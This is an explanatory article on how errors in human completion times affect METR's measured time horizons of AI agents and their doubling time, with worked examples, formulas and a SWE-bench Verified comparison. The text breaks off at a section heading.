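# How human baseline methods affect the measured time horizons of AI agents and their growth rate

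## How human completion times become a time horizon and a doubling time

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program, called a scaffold, that lets it execute commands, read the results and continue over many steps. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take people an hour, on most of the shorter ones and on few of the much longer ones. METR, a non-profit research organisation, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The paper found that the horizon of the leading models of each period had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

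Ordinary benchmarks are awkward for such long-run comparisons because most cover a narrow range of difficulty. Models climb from near zero to near the ceiling within a few years, so researchers have to compare progress across unrelated tests by eye. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the paper, explained that the team wanted one vertical axis for the whole period. They used human completion time because it measures a three-second choice and an eight-hour project in the same unit.

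The hours on that axis measure how long tasks take people. According to METR's continually updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so an agent's time horizon doesn't show how long it runs.

### The tasks and the people who timed them

METR's original suite of March 2025, TH1, contains 170 tasks from three sets.

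| Task set | Tasks | Human time | Who attempted them | How METR set the length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | METR staff | Successful times |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Contractors | Successful times; researchers' estimates for 21 tasks |
| RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) | 7 | 8 hours | Contractors | Fixed at 8 hours |

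A typical SWAA task asks which of four files is most likely to contain a password. HCAST tasks start at about a minute, for looking up a fact on Wikipedia. Others include fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) and working out how one data format maps onto another and writing the conversion script (56 minutes). The longer ones take a working day. One RE-Bench task is to repair a language model whose embeddings, the vectors that represent words, are in scrambled order.

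Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines (timed human attempts) totalling 2,529 hours. Contractors made 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench and succeeded in 286. Staff made the other 249 on SWAA and succeeded in 236. The contractors were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, averaging about five years' experience. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. On HCAST, they earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other baseliners' times.

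That arrangement adds seconds or tens of seconds of overhead to every attempt, which would make up most of the measured time on a two-second task. For SWAA, METR's staff therefore used a purpose-built web application that timed each attempt from the end of the general instructions to the answer. Each task got three or four attempts.

RE-Bench fixes each task's length at eight hours instead of deriving it from human completion times. Contractors had eight hours to get the highest score they could, and METR then set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. Human performance therefore determines the score an agent needs to pass, but not the task's assigned length.

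### From several human times to one task length

For SWAA and most of HCAST, a task's length is the geometric mean of its successful baselines, which is the nth root of the product of n completion times. Suppose three engineers finish a task in 30, 40 and 180 minutes. The product is 216,000 and its cube root is 60, so the task counts as 60 minutes long. The ordinary average would be 83 minutes. If the slowest engineer had needed 360 minutes, the ordinary average would have risen to 143 minutes, but the geometric mean only to 76. The calculation would exclude a fourth engineer who gave up after two hours.

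The geometric mean is the ordinary average computed on a logarithmic scale. Kwa and colleagues chose it because it predicts agents' success better than the ordinary average does, and because human completion times are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve and the times themselves have a long tail of slow attempts.

The rest of the calculation also uses logarithms. The tasks in TH1 range from one second to thirty hours, a factor of about 100,000. On an ordinary scale, nearly everything under an hour would sit close to zero, and a few very long tasks would dominate any fit. On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios take up equal distances, so the step from one minute to two is as large as the step from four hours to eight. METR's fit assumes that these are also equal steps in difficulty for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dispute that assumption in *On the estimation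 and validity of AI time horizons*, and their alternative curve changes some horizon estimates.

### From task lengths to a horizon

Each agent attempts each task about eight times (METR has since moved to six). An automatic scorer grades every attempt, and where the score is a matter of degree METR converts it to success or failure with a threshold. On HCAST the threshold is the same target score that the human baseliners had to reach. METR then fits a curve to each agent's results:

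p = σ(β(log h − log t))

- p is the probability that the agent succeeds at the task.
- t is the task's length in human time.
- h is the agent's 50% time horizon.
- β is the steepness of the curve, that is, how fast success falls off as tasks get longer.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

The values of t come from the human data. For each agent, logistic regression finds the h and β that best match the observed successes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%.

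A hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.7, using base-2 logarithms, would have a predicted success rate of 80% on a 15-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task, 33% on a two-hour task and 20% on a four-hour task. Because success declines gradually with task length, the agent's 80% horizon of 15 minutes is only a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real agents, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

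An agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks near its time horizon, so human completion time leaves much of their difficulty unexplained. GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

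The fit also corrects for near-duplicate tasks. HCAST and SWAA tasks come in families, such as a set of crossword puzzles of different sizes, and an agent that can do one task in a family can often do the others. METR weights each task in a family of n by 1/√n, so nine related puzzles count as three tasks.

METR's method is related to item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams. In item response theory, the analyst estimates the difficulty of each question from test-takers' answers. METR instead uses the logarithm of human time as the difficulty, so an agent's ability can be expressed in minutes rather than abstract points. But any error in the human times passes directly into the horizon, because the agents' results cannot correct it.

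### From horizons to a doubling time

The growth rate comes from a second, simpler fit. METR takes the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon and draws the best straight line through those values against release date:

log₂ h = a + b × (release date in days)

Here a sets the height of the line and b is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/b days. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the first fit estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the exponential pattern is an empirical result, not an assumption of that fit.

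Kwa and colleagues obtained a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240) from 12 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025. As a rough check, the horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. That is a factor of 3,300, or nearly twelve doublings in about six years, which is about one every six months.

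In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced the 207-day estimate by re-estimating the time horizons of 14 models on TH1.1, an enlarged suite of 228 tasks. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, although METR had to carry over the old estimates for the three earliest models. For models released since 2023, it was 131 days, compared with 165 on the old suite. The 207-day and 131-day figures are not directly comparable, because the newer one excludes models from before 2023 and uses a revised set of tasks. METR has since changed the suite again, to TH2.

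### What the confidence intervals contain

The interval of 166 to 240 days comes from a hierarchical bootstrap, a method for estimating how much a result might have differed with another sample of data. It has three levels:

1. Draw task families at random, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others drop out.
2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks in the same way.
3. Within each task drawn, draw the agents' runs in the same way.

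The analyst then refits every agent's curve and the line through the horizons, and records the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of the doubling times as the interval.

The same procedure gives much wider intervals for individual horizons. On TH1, METR put GPT-5 at 138 minutes with an interval of 68 to 281, about a factor of two either way, whereas the doubling time is uncertain by only about 19%. The doubling time is less uncertain because the agents share errors. A draw with easy tasks raises every agent's horizon, which moves the trend line up without changing its slope much. METR was therefore more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon.

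Each task, however, has the same length, t, in every bootstrap sample that includes it, whether t is the geometric mean of several close times or one researcher's guess. ErnestScribbler's (2026) main complaint in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, is that METR's analysis treats human times as exactly known, even where few people attempted the task or none succeeded. Kwa and colleagues multiplied the lengths by random noise in a separate test of their forecasts, but the published interval does not include that noise. It covers uncertainty about which tasks and runs were sampled, and assumes that every human time is right.

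### Two questions about an error in human time

How much an error in the human completion times matters depends on whether it changes the level of the time horizons or their doubling time.

A constant-factor error, which multiplies all task lengths by the same number, changes the level of the time horizons but not their doubling time. If every task in the suite really takes people half as long as METR recorded, correcting the times lowers every log t by the same amount and halves every fitted horizon. The horizon of o3 drops from 110 minutes to 55, and that of GPT-2 from 2 seconds to 1. The line through the horizons moves down by one doubling and keeps its slope, so the doubling time is still 207 days.

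A length-dependent error, whose size differs between short and long tasks, can change the slope. GPT-2 and GPT-3 succeeded only on tasks lasting seconds, so short tasks determine the early end of the trend and long tasks the recent end. Suppose METR's times are correct for tasks of seconds but twice too long for tasks of an hour or more. Correcting them would leave GPT-2's time horizon at 2 seconds but halve o3's to 55 minutes. The six years between the two models would then contain a little under eleven doublings instead of nearly twelve, and the doubling time, judged by those end points alone, would lengthen by about 9%. The same error would make a larger difference over a shorter period with fewer doublings.

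The doubling time affects forecasts far more than the starting horizon does. Kwa and colleagues started from o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes, and assumed that horizons double every 218 days. A horizon of one working month (167 hours) is about eight doublings away, so models would reach it 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving o1's horizon would delay that date by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

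The way METR collected its data does not guarantee that the errors are constant and therefore harmless. Staff with a precise clock timed the tasks that take a few seconds, contractors under a bonus scheme timed those that take minutes or hours, and the eight-hour research tasks have their length by definition. The measurement method therefore changes with task length, and recent models differ from early ones in the length of the tasks they can complete.

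## The case that growth rates survive errors in human times

METR's researchers knew that their human times were rough when they published the trend. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's lead authors, explained in a January 2026 note for METR that building tasks and paying people to attempt them were both very expensive, so the team did the least work needed for a sufficiently robust result. Kwa considered the most important numbers to be the slope of the long-run trend and the date at which it would reach one working month, not any particular model's exact horizon. On this view, errors in human times can make individual horizons badly wrong but leave the growth rate nearly right. The growth rate depends only on how models compare with one another, and most errors affect them all in much the same way.

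### A constant factor cancels

Suppose the correct length of every task is c times the length METR recorded. In METR's success curve, p = σ(β(log h − log t)), an agent's chance of success depends only on the difference between the logarithms of its horizon h and the task's length t. Multiplying both by c leaves that difference as it was:

log(ch) − log(ct) = log h − log t

The agent's record of successes and failures has not changed either. If h and β gave the best fit to the old lengths, then ch and the same β give the best fit to the new ones, because they predict the same probability of success on every task as before. Each agent's horizon is therefore multiplied by c.

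The trend line goes through the logarithms of the horizons, where multiplying by c means adding log₂ c:

log₂(ch) = (a + log₂ c) + b × (release date in days)

Only the height of the line has changed, from a to a + log₂ c. The slope is still b, so the doubling time is still 1/b days.

Consider a hypothetical case in which three models are released 400 days apart and people need only half the recorded time for every task, so c is one half.

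| Model | Release day | Horizon with recorded times | log₂ | Horizon with halved times | log₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 minutes | 2 | 2 minutes | 1 |
| B | 400 | 16 minutes | 4 | 8 minutes | 3 |
| C | 800 | 64 minutes | 6 | 32 minutes | 5 |

Halving every human time halves every horizon, which lowers its base-2 logarithm by one. With either set of times, the horizon doubles four times in 800 days, or once every 200 days.

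The result doesn't depend on the logistic curve. Nguyen and Fithian define a horizon more generally, as the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to a chosen value, and assume only that success declines as tasks get longer. For any such curve, multiplying all task lengths by c also multiplies the 50% or 80% horizon by c.

Some real disputes about human times are at least close to this case. Kwa estimated in the METR note that averaging successful times with the ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean would raise human times by about 25%. If the increase were the same for short and long tasks, o3's horizon would rise from 110 minutes to about 138 and the doubling time would stay at 207 days. Kwa also expected top engineers, such as those at AI companies, to be faster than METR's baseliners, so using their times would shorten the task lengths. Kwa thought applying the same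 convention throughout mattered more than which one METR chose.

### Errors that models share

The choice of tasks causes errors too, since an unusually easy set raises many agents' horizons at once. One can write the measured horizon of model j as

One can write the measured horizon of model j as

log₂(measured horizon) = log₂(true horizon) + u + eⱼ

where u is an error common to all models and eⱼ is an error peculiar to model j. Anyone who wants the level for a single model has to live with both. The growth rate between two models, however, comes from subtracting one logarithm from the other, and u disappears in the subtraction. The same happens when METR fits a line through a dozen models, since adding the same number to every point cannot tilt the line.

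Kwa and colleagues found evidence that the common error is substantial. Success rates across tasks had an average correlation of 0.73 between pairs of models, but much of that arises because all models do worse on longer tasks. They also compared how far each model did better or worse on a task than its length predicted, and the average correlation was still 0.40. A task that is harder for one model than its length predicts tends to be harder for the others too.

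The interval for a single model reflects both kinds of error and can be very wide. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released in late 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5, according to the METR note. The error bars for a comparison between two models are only "a bit smaller", since a correlation of 0.40 leaves plenty of error that models do not share. Kwa saw little point in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

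Models far apart in ability share even less of the error. GPT-2's horizon depends on tasks lasting seconds and o3's on tasks lasting minutes or hours, so an unlucky selection of long tasks would hardly affect GPT-2. The distance between the two models also protects the slope. Kwa gives the example that GPT-2's true horizon might be 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds, and says the slope would be "pretty similar" either way. Reaching o3's 110 minutes takes 13.7 doublings from 0.5 seconds and 11.1 from 3 seconds. Using only those end points, a sixfold difference in GPT-2's horizon changes the doubling time by about a fifth. The slope of the fitted line changes less than that, because it also depends on the models in between.

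### Why forecasters care more about the slope

If horizons keep doubling at a steady pace, the wait until they reach some target is

wait = D × log₂(H / h)

where D is the doubling time, H the target and h the present horizon. In the forecast by Kwa and colleagues from o1's 39 minutes to a working month, log₂(H / h) is eight and D is 218 days, which gives their 4.8 years.

An error in the horizon h changes only the number of doublings. Dividing o1's horizon by ten adds 3.3 doublings, or about two years. An error in the doubling time D changes the length of all eight doublings, so doubling D would delay the date as much as reducing o1's horizon from 39 minutes to 9 seconds.

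In the same calculation, an error of one eighth in the doubling time, about 27 days, shifts the forecast date as much as a factor-of-two error in the horizon. A rough estimate of the horizon is therefore good enough, but the doubling time has to be correct to within about 10% to give a date correct to within half a year.

The further ahead a forecast looks, the more the slope matters relative to the starting level. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) revisited a January 2026 forecast of the longest horizon METR would measure by the end of that year. The forecast started from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. The growth rate from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra chose a median of 24 because growth might recently have sped up. In one year, a five-hour horizon grows to about 18 hours with METR's doubling time of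 196 days and about 34 hours with its more recent one of 131 days. Over that period, the choice of slope changes the result by nearly a factor of two, about as much as a factor-of-two error in the starting level would.

By early March METR had put the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally but already considered the January forecast much too conservative. A working month is fewer than four doublings from 12 hours, so halving the level would lengthen the wait for a one-month horizon by about a quarter, compared with only an eighth when starting from o1. The level therefore matters more to this forecast as the leading models approach the target.

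### What happens when the human times are perturbed

Kwa and colleagues also tested how sensitive the forecast was to several sources of uncertainty. For each source, they altered the data at random 10,000 times, refitted the trend each time and recorded when it reached a time horizon of one working month.

| Source of uncertainty | What they altered |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Which tasks were in the suite, by resampling |
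| Runs | Which of the agents' attempts counted, by resampling |
| Models | Which models were on the trend line, by resampling |
| Analysis settings | The weighting of related tasks, and the strength of a penalty on steep success curves |
| Human times | Every task's length, by a separate random factor |

The random factors for human times followed the spread that METR had seen among real baselines. In the first version of the paper, which had a doubling time of 212 days, the combined result was a central estimate of late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. Most of the interval's width came from the choice of tasks and runs. According to Kwa's later note for METR, noise in the human times had minimal impact.

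Errors in human times had little impact because an agent's horizon depends on many tasks. If METR overestimated the times for some tasks and underestimated them for others, the errors largely average out, and any remaining error affects all agents with similar horizons.

Independent errors still make growth look slightly too fast, because they spread the recorded task lengths slightly too far apart. METR is more likely to have overestimated than underestimated the length of a task at the very top of the recorded range, and the reverse is true at the bottom. The effect is small because METR's tasks cover a wide range of lengths. If task lengths are spread evenly over 17 doublings, roughly from one second to thirty hours, and the typical error on a task is a factor of two, the measured growth rate is about 4% too high.

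Kwa and colleagues also ran checks that moved the times in one direction instead of scattering them. They kept only the tasks with at least two baselines and ran the analysis twice, once with the fastest time on each task and once with the slowest. They describe the results as largely robust to these changes, although they ran the checks on a slightly earlier version of the data.

The two-year interval reflects only uncertainty about the past trend. The paper states that most of the uncertainty about the date comes from whether the trend will continue and whether the tasks resemble real work. The choice of which part of the past to extrapolate also matters more than the noise. Extrapolating from only the six models from 2024 and 2025 put half the probability in 2027 and early 2028.

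### The condition on which the argument rests

This argument holds only if the errors are unrelated to task length. Errors can differ from task to task, but the average error, expressed as a ratio, has to be about the same for tasks of a few seconds as for tasks of many hours. The 10,000 perturbations could not test this, and more repetitions would not have helped, because the random factors had the same distribution for every task.

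Kwa replies in the METR note that the range of task lengths limits the error in the growth rate even when the condition fails. Kwa put the range at roughly a factor of 10,000, or 13 doublings. If human times were double their true values only at the long end, the growth rate would be off by one doubling in 13, or about 8%. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis is consistent with an error of that size. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger baseliners, which would introduce an error that varies with task length.

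The reply works for the trend since 2019 but much less well for recent changes in speed. Kwa relays an objection from Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, that most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could mislead METR about how much progress accelerated in 2025. Horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper appeared, which is only 2.6 doublings. If METR's estimates were accurate for tasks at the bottom of that range but double the true length for tasks at the top, horizons would really have grown threefold, and the true doubling time would have been about 60% longer than the measured one.

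## The case that errors varying with task length distort growth rates

The equations behind the constant-factor result also give the effect of a length-dependent error on the doubling time. On SWE-bench Verified, errors of this kind seem to have cut the measured doubling time by about half.

### Shift and stretch

Suppose a task's correct length is t, but the data contain a different length, t′, which follows the rule

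log t′ = a + b × log t

Here a and b describe the error in the task lengths and are unrelated to the a and b of the trend line. The parameter a is a shift. If b is 1, the shift multiplies every length by the same number, which is the constant-factor error that does not change the doubling time. The parameter b is a stretch. Short and long tasks are too far apart in the data when b is above 1 and too close together when b is below 1. With a b of 1.1, two tasks whose correct lengths differ by a factor of 1,000 differ by a factor of about 2,000 in the data.

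Solving the rule for log t and substituting it into the exponent of METR's success curve gives

β(log h − log t) = (β/b) × ((a + b × log h) − log t′)

The right-hand side has the same form as the left, with a new horizon and a new steepness:

log h′ = a + b × log h  and  β′ = β/b

As with a constant factor, the new curve predicts the same chance of success on each task as the original curve, so if h and β were the best fit to the correct lengths, h′ and β′ are the best fit to the wrong ones.

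The trend line for the correct horizons is log₂ h = k + (release date)/D, where k is the line's height at day zero and D is the doubling time. Applying the rule to it gives

log₂ h′ = (a + b × k) + b × (release date)/D

The doubling time is now D/b. The shift has dropped out and the stretch has not.

The three hypothetical models come out 400 days apart and have correct horizons of 4, 16 and 64 minutes. If a is −3 and b is 1.5, with task lengths in base-2 logarithms of minutes, the data are right for 64-minute tasks but make shorter ones look too short.

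| Model | Release day | Correct horizon | log₂ | Horizon with stretched times | log₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 minutes | 2 | 1 minute | 0 |
| B | 400 | 16 minutes | 4 | 8 minutes | 3 |
| C | 800 | 64 minutes | 6 | 64 minutes | 6 |

The best model's horizon is exactly right, yet the doubling time has fallen from 200 days to 133, which is 200 divided by 1.5.

The agents' results cannot reveal a stretch, because the success curves fit as well as before and a straight trend line stays straight. Switching to the 80% horizon doesn't help, because its doubling time is also divided by b. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 204 days for the 80% horizon and 207 days for the 50% horizon, but the two would have agreed equally well if every task length had been stretched.

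The steepness β is not enough to identify a stretch, which makes the curve shallower, because task sets also differ in steepness for other reasons. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, with assumed lengths of 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems. The success curves were much steeper than on METR's own tasks. Wrong lengths alone could explain this only if hard problems took about 40 times as long as easy ones instead of five times, which METR thought unlikely. Hard problems are probably harder in ways that have little to do with length. Finding a stretch therefore requires more data on how long tasks take people.

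The rule is exact only for an unpenalised fit. Until March 2026, METR's code did not simply look for the curve that best matched an agent's results. It maximised

C × (log-likelihood) − β²

with C set to 10. The log-likelihood measures how well the curve matches the results, and the β² term penalises steep curves. Because a stretch changes β to β/b, the penalty weighs differently on the stretched and unstretched fits, and the horizons no longer follow the rule exactly. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) called the penalty a mistake and described the fix, which was to make C so large that the penalty has no practical effect. The fix lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. For results from before then, the rule is an approximation.

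Real errors rarely follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale either. The stretch may be large among tasks of a few minutes and absent among tasks of several hours. The relevant b for a given period is then roughly the average stretch over the task lengths that the leading horizons crossed in that period.

### The SWE-bench Verified comparison

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues, mostly bug reports, from twelve open-source Python projects. An agent receives the issue and the code and must write a change that passes the project's tests. Kwa and colleagues used it to check whether their trend held on a benchmark they had not built. Horizons again grew exponentially from late 2023 through 2024, but the doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

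The two sets of human times came from very different procedures. Nobody had timed people on SWE-bench Verified. Instead, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 Python developers screened candidate tasks and estimated how long a developer would need to decide on a fix and write it. They were not necessarily experts in the projects, but had time to learn the code first. Their estimates were for an engineer who had also spent a few hours with the code, and OpenAI notes that they assume the engineer can find the solution. METR timed its contractors, who usually first saw a task when the clock started.

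The annotators put each task into one of four time ranges. Kwa and colleagues converted each range to a single length by taking the geometric mean of its endpoints, with 16 hours as the upper end of the longest range. To check the annotations, they paid for seven baselines on six of the tasks. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) gives the share of tasks in each range.

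| Annotators' range | Share of tasks | Length assigned | Average measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 3.9 minutes | 32.9 minutes (four tasks) |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 30 minutes | none |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 120 minutes | 131.6 minutes (two tasks) |
| Over 4 hours | under 1% | 480 minutes | none |

The four tasks annotated as "under 15 minutes" took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, while the estimates for the longer tasks were about right. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the annotations understate how long the easiest tasks take, which lowers the horizons of weaker models in particular and steepens the trend. The horizons of the six models are consistent with this.

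| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 18.2 minutes | 5.9 minutes | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29.0 minutes | 16.9 minutes | 1.7 |
| o1 | 39.2 minutes | 51.2 minutes | 0.8 |

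The ratio falls unevenly from 7.8 to 0.8, whereas a constant factor would have kept it about the same in every row. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the six pairs has a slope of 2.0, so each doubling on METR's tasks went with about two doublings on SWE-bench Verified.

The baselines allow a rough test of whether the human times alone could produce the doubling time observed on SWE-bench Verified. If t is the measured time and t′ the assigned length, then between the shortest range and the one-to-four-hour range, t rises fourfold (2 doublings), while t′ rises from 3.9 to 120 minutes (4.9 doublings). The ratio of these doublings, b, is about 2.5. Dividing 143 days by b gives a predicted doubling time of roughly 58 days, fairly close to the observed 70 days.

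Kwa and colleagues did not make this calculation, and it is based on very few tasks. Leaving out the 8-minute task changes the prediction to 38 days, and leaving out the 84-minute task changes it to 71 days. Brand and Denain consider the check too small for strong conclusions because it covers about 1% of the benchmark. They add that METR does not specify how familiar its engineers were with the code.

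Some of the stretch also comes from METR's conversion. The annotators said only "under 15 minutes", which METR converted to 3.9 minutes, the geometric mean of 1 and 15. But even if METR had counted every task in that range as a full 15 minutes, b would still be 1.5.

The rule predicts the horizons themselves much less accurately than their growth. Extending the line through the two measured ranges to shorter tasks gives horizons on SWE-bench Verified of about 6 minutes for o1 and about 4 seconds for Claude 3 Opus. The actual horizons were some ten times longer. Agents apparently find these issues easier than METR tasks that take a contractor equally long. This may be because the code is public, and Brand and Denain think models probably saw these projects, and even some of the specific issues, in training. Such familiarity would explain some of the faster growth if it helped the newer models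 more, but not if it lengthened all six models' horizons by the same factor.

Differences in scaffolds may also explain part of the gap between 70 and 143 days. The results came from the benchmark's public repository, and Brand and Denain report that GPT-4o solved 23% of the tasks with one scaffold and 33% with another. If the newer models had better scaffolds, part of the gap comes from the scaffolds rather than from human times. Still, the measured stretch is in the right direction and large enough to account for the whole gap, so wrong lengths for the easy tasks remain the most likely main cause.

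METR used the same annotations in its 2025 comparison of benchmarks and warned that estimated trends are fairly sensitive to the distribution of task lengths. OpenAI has since stopped evaluating its models on SWE-bench Verified, but the lesson about annotated times applies to any benchmark whose task lengths are people's estimates.

### Fixed overhead on short tasks

Contractors took about 29 minutes longer than the assigned length on the short SWE-bench tasks and about 12 minutes longer on the longer ones. The difference looks more like the time a newcomer spends once per task finding the relevant part of an unfamiliar project than a percentage slowdown, which would have grown with task length. Time spent this way multiplies the length of a small fix but hardly changes the length of an afternoon's work.

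METR's own tasks contain a similar cost. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and noted how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer took between 25% and 75% of it. If that overhead is a fixed number of minutes, c, the recorded length is

t′ = t + c

On a logarithmic scale, a fixed overhead of c minutes in the recorded times shrinks the differences between short tasks. The local value of b is t/(t + c), the share of the recorded time that people spend on the task itself. It would be between 0.25 and 0.75 for tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, and it approaches 1 as tasks get longer. With five minutes of overhead, for example, a 5-minute task is recorded as 10 minutes and an 80-minute task as 85. If an agent's correct horizon grows from 5 to 80 minutes, it has doubled four times, but the recorded times show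 only 3.1 doublings.

This error makes growth look too slow, and it matters most for models whose horizons were a few minutes long. GPT-4 1106, from November 2023, had a horizon of 8.6 minutes, and o3 reached 110 minutes about 17 months later. That is 3.7 doublings, or one every 4.7 months. If four minutes of every recorded task length were overhead, the horizons would be 4.6 and 106 minutes. That would be 4.5 doublings, or one every 3.8 months.

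Removing the overhead of reading instructions would barely change the trend since 2019, because GPT-2's two-second horizon comes from SWAA, where the timer excludes the general instructions, and o3 would lose only 4% of its horizon. The removal would mostly shift growth from the years before 2023 to the years after, so an error in the middle of the task-length range can hide an acceleration while leaving the long-run average nearly unchanged. It is less clear whether METR should remove the overhead, because an agent has to read the same instructions.

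The recordings also show that baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they needed, such as how to forward a network port. If that share is about the same for short and long tasks, it changes all task times by a constant factor and doesn't distort the growth rate.

### How much drift the long-run trend can absorb

The stretch rule turns Kwa's reply, that a wide range of task lengths limits the damage, into a formula for a drift of any size. Suppose the error drifts steadily, so that by the top of the range the recorded lengths are too long by a factor F relative to those at the bottom. If the correct lengths span a factor R, then

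b = 1 + log F / log R

In Kwa's example of a twofold drift over a 10,000-fold range of task lengths, b is about 1.08, so a measured doubling time of 207 days should have been about 223 days. The drift would have to exceed a factor of four for the correct doubling time to pass 240 days, the upper end of the published interval.

SWE-bench Verified did not have the protection of a wide range of task lengths. Its assigned lengths were too short by a factor of 8.4 in the lowest range and 1.1 in the one-to-four-hour range. The error therefore changed nearly eightfold between the two ranges, while the measured times differed by a factor of only four. A change of that size across METR's full range would give a b of 1.22 instead of 2.5. Kwa's reply shows only that a wide range dilutes the errors, not that they are small.

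### Errors at the long end fall on the recent trend

Tom Cunningham's objection, from the METR note, concerns an error only in the estimated lengths of the longest tasks. Such an error would not change the older models' horizons, so it would distort only the last year or two of the trend.

Suppose horizons really double every 131 days, METR's figure for models since 2023 on TH1.1. A year then contains 2.8 doublings. If over that year the leading models move from tasks with correct lengths to tasks whose recorded lengths are twice the correct ones, METR will measure one doubling that never happened. It will count 3.8 doublings, and the doubling time will appear to be 96 days. The same false doubling does less harm over a longer period:

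| Period | Real doublings | Measured doublings | Measured doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.8 | 3.8 | 96 days |
| 2 years | 5.6 | 6.6 | 111 days |
| 3 years | 8.4 | 9.4 | 117 days |
| 6 years | 16.7 | 17.7 | 124 days |

These figures compare only the first and last models. When a line is fitted through many evenly spaced models, its slope also depends on when the overestimate begins. A twofold overestimate that begins abruptly halfway through the period raises the slope as much as one and a half false doublings between the first and last models would. If it affects only the last tenth of the models, the effect is equivalent to about half a false doubling.

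METR's doubling time on TH1.1 is shorter for more recent periods, falling to 89 days for models since 2024. Progress may have sped up, but the same pattern would appear if the lengths assigned to tasks were increasingly overestimated towards the top of the range. The human data there are thin, with measured times for only 5 of TH1.1's 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique posted on LessWrong, points out that the original suite also had just 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range through which the leading models of 2025 advanced.

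The longest recorded task lengths may be too long. In a March 2026 note, METR estimated that 80% of estimated lengths are within a factor of four of the correct one. With that much noise, the tasks with the longest recorded lengths are disproportionately those whose lengths METR has overestimated. When METR capped every length at eight hours as a test, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10% to 15%, and those of older models fell less.

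A reduction of that size is about a fifth of a doubling. If it applied only to the end of a one-year period, it would lengthen a doubling time of 131 days to about 140. The cap is a limited test, however, because it cannot correct a two-hour task recorded as six hours, and it wrongly shortens any task that really takes more than eight hours.

Other errors instead make long tasks look shorter than they are. Kwa and colleagues expected their time estimates for the longest tasks to be too low, because METR averages only successful attempts, and on many long tasks fewer than half of the attempts succeed. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* adds that baseliners could drop tasks that were going badly and mostly had to stop at eight hours, which removes slow attempts from the average. Giving the hardest tasks to the strongest engineers would shorten the recorded times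 further.

The direction of the net error matters over a single year. If a doubling time of 131 days, measured over one year, includes one false doubling, the correct figure is 204 days, which is close to the long-run trend and means that recent growth has barely accelerated. If the measurement missed a doubling, the correct figure is 96 days.

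## The case for a different comparison with humans

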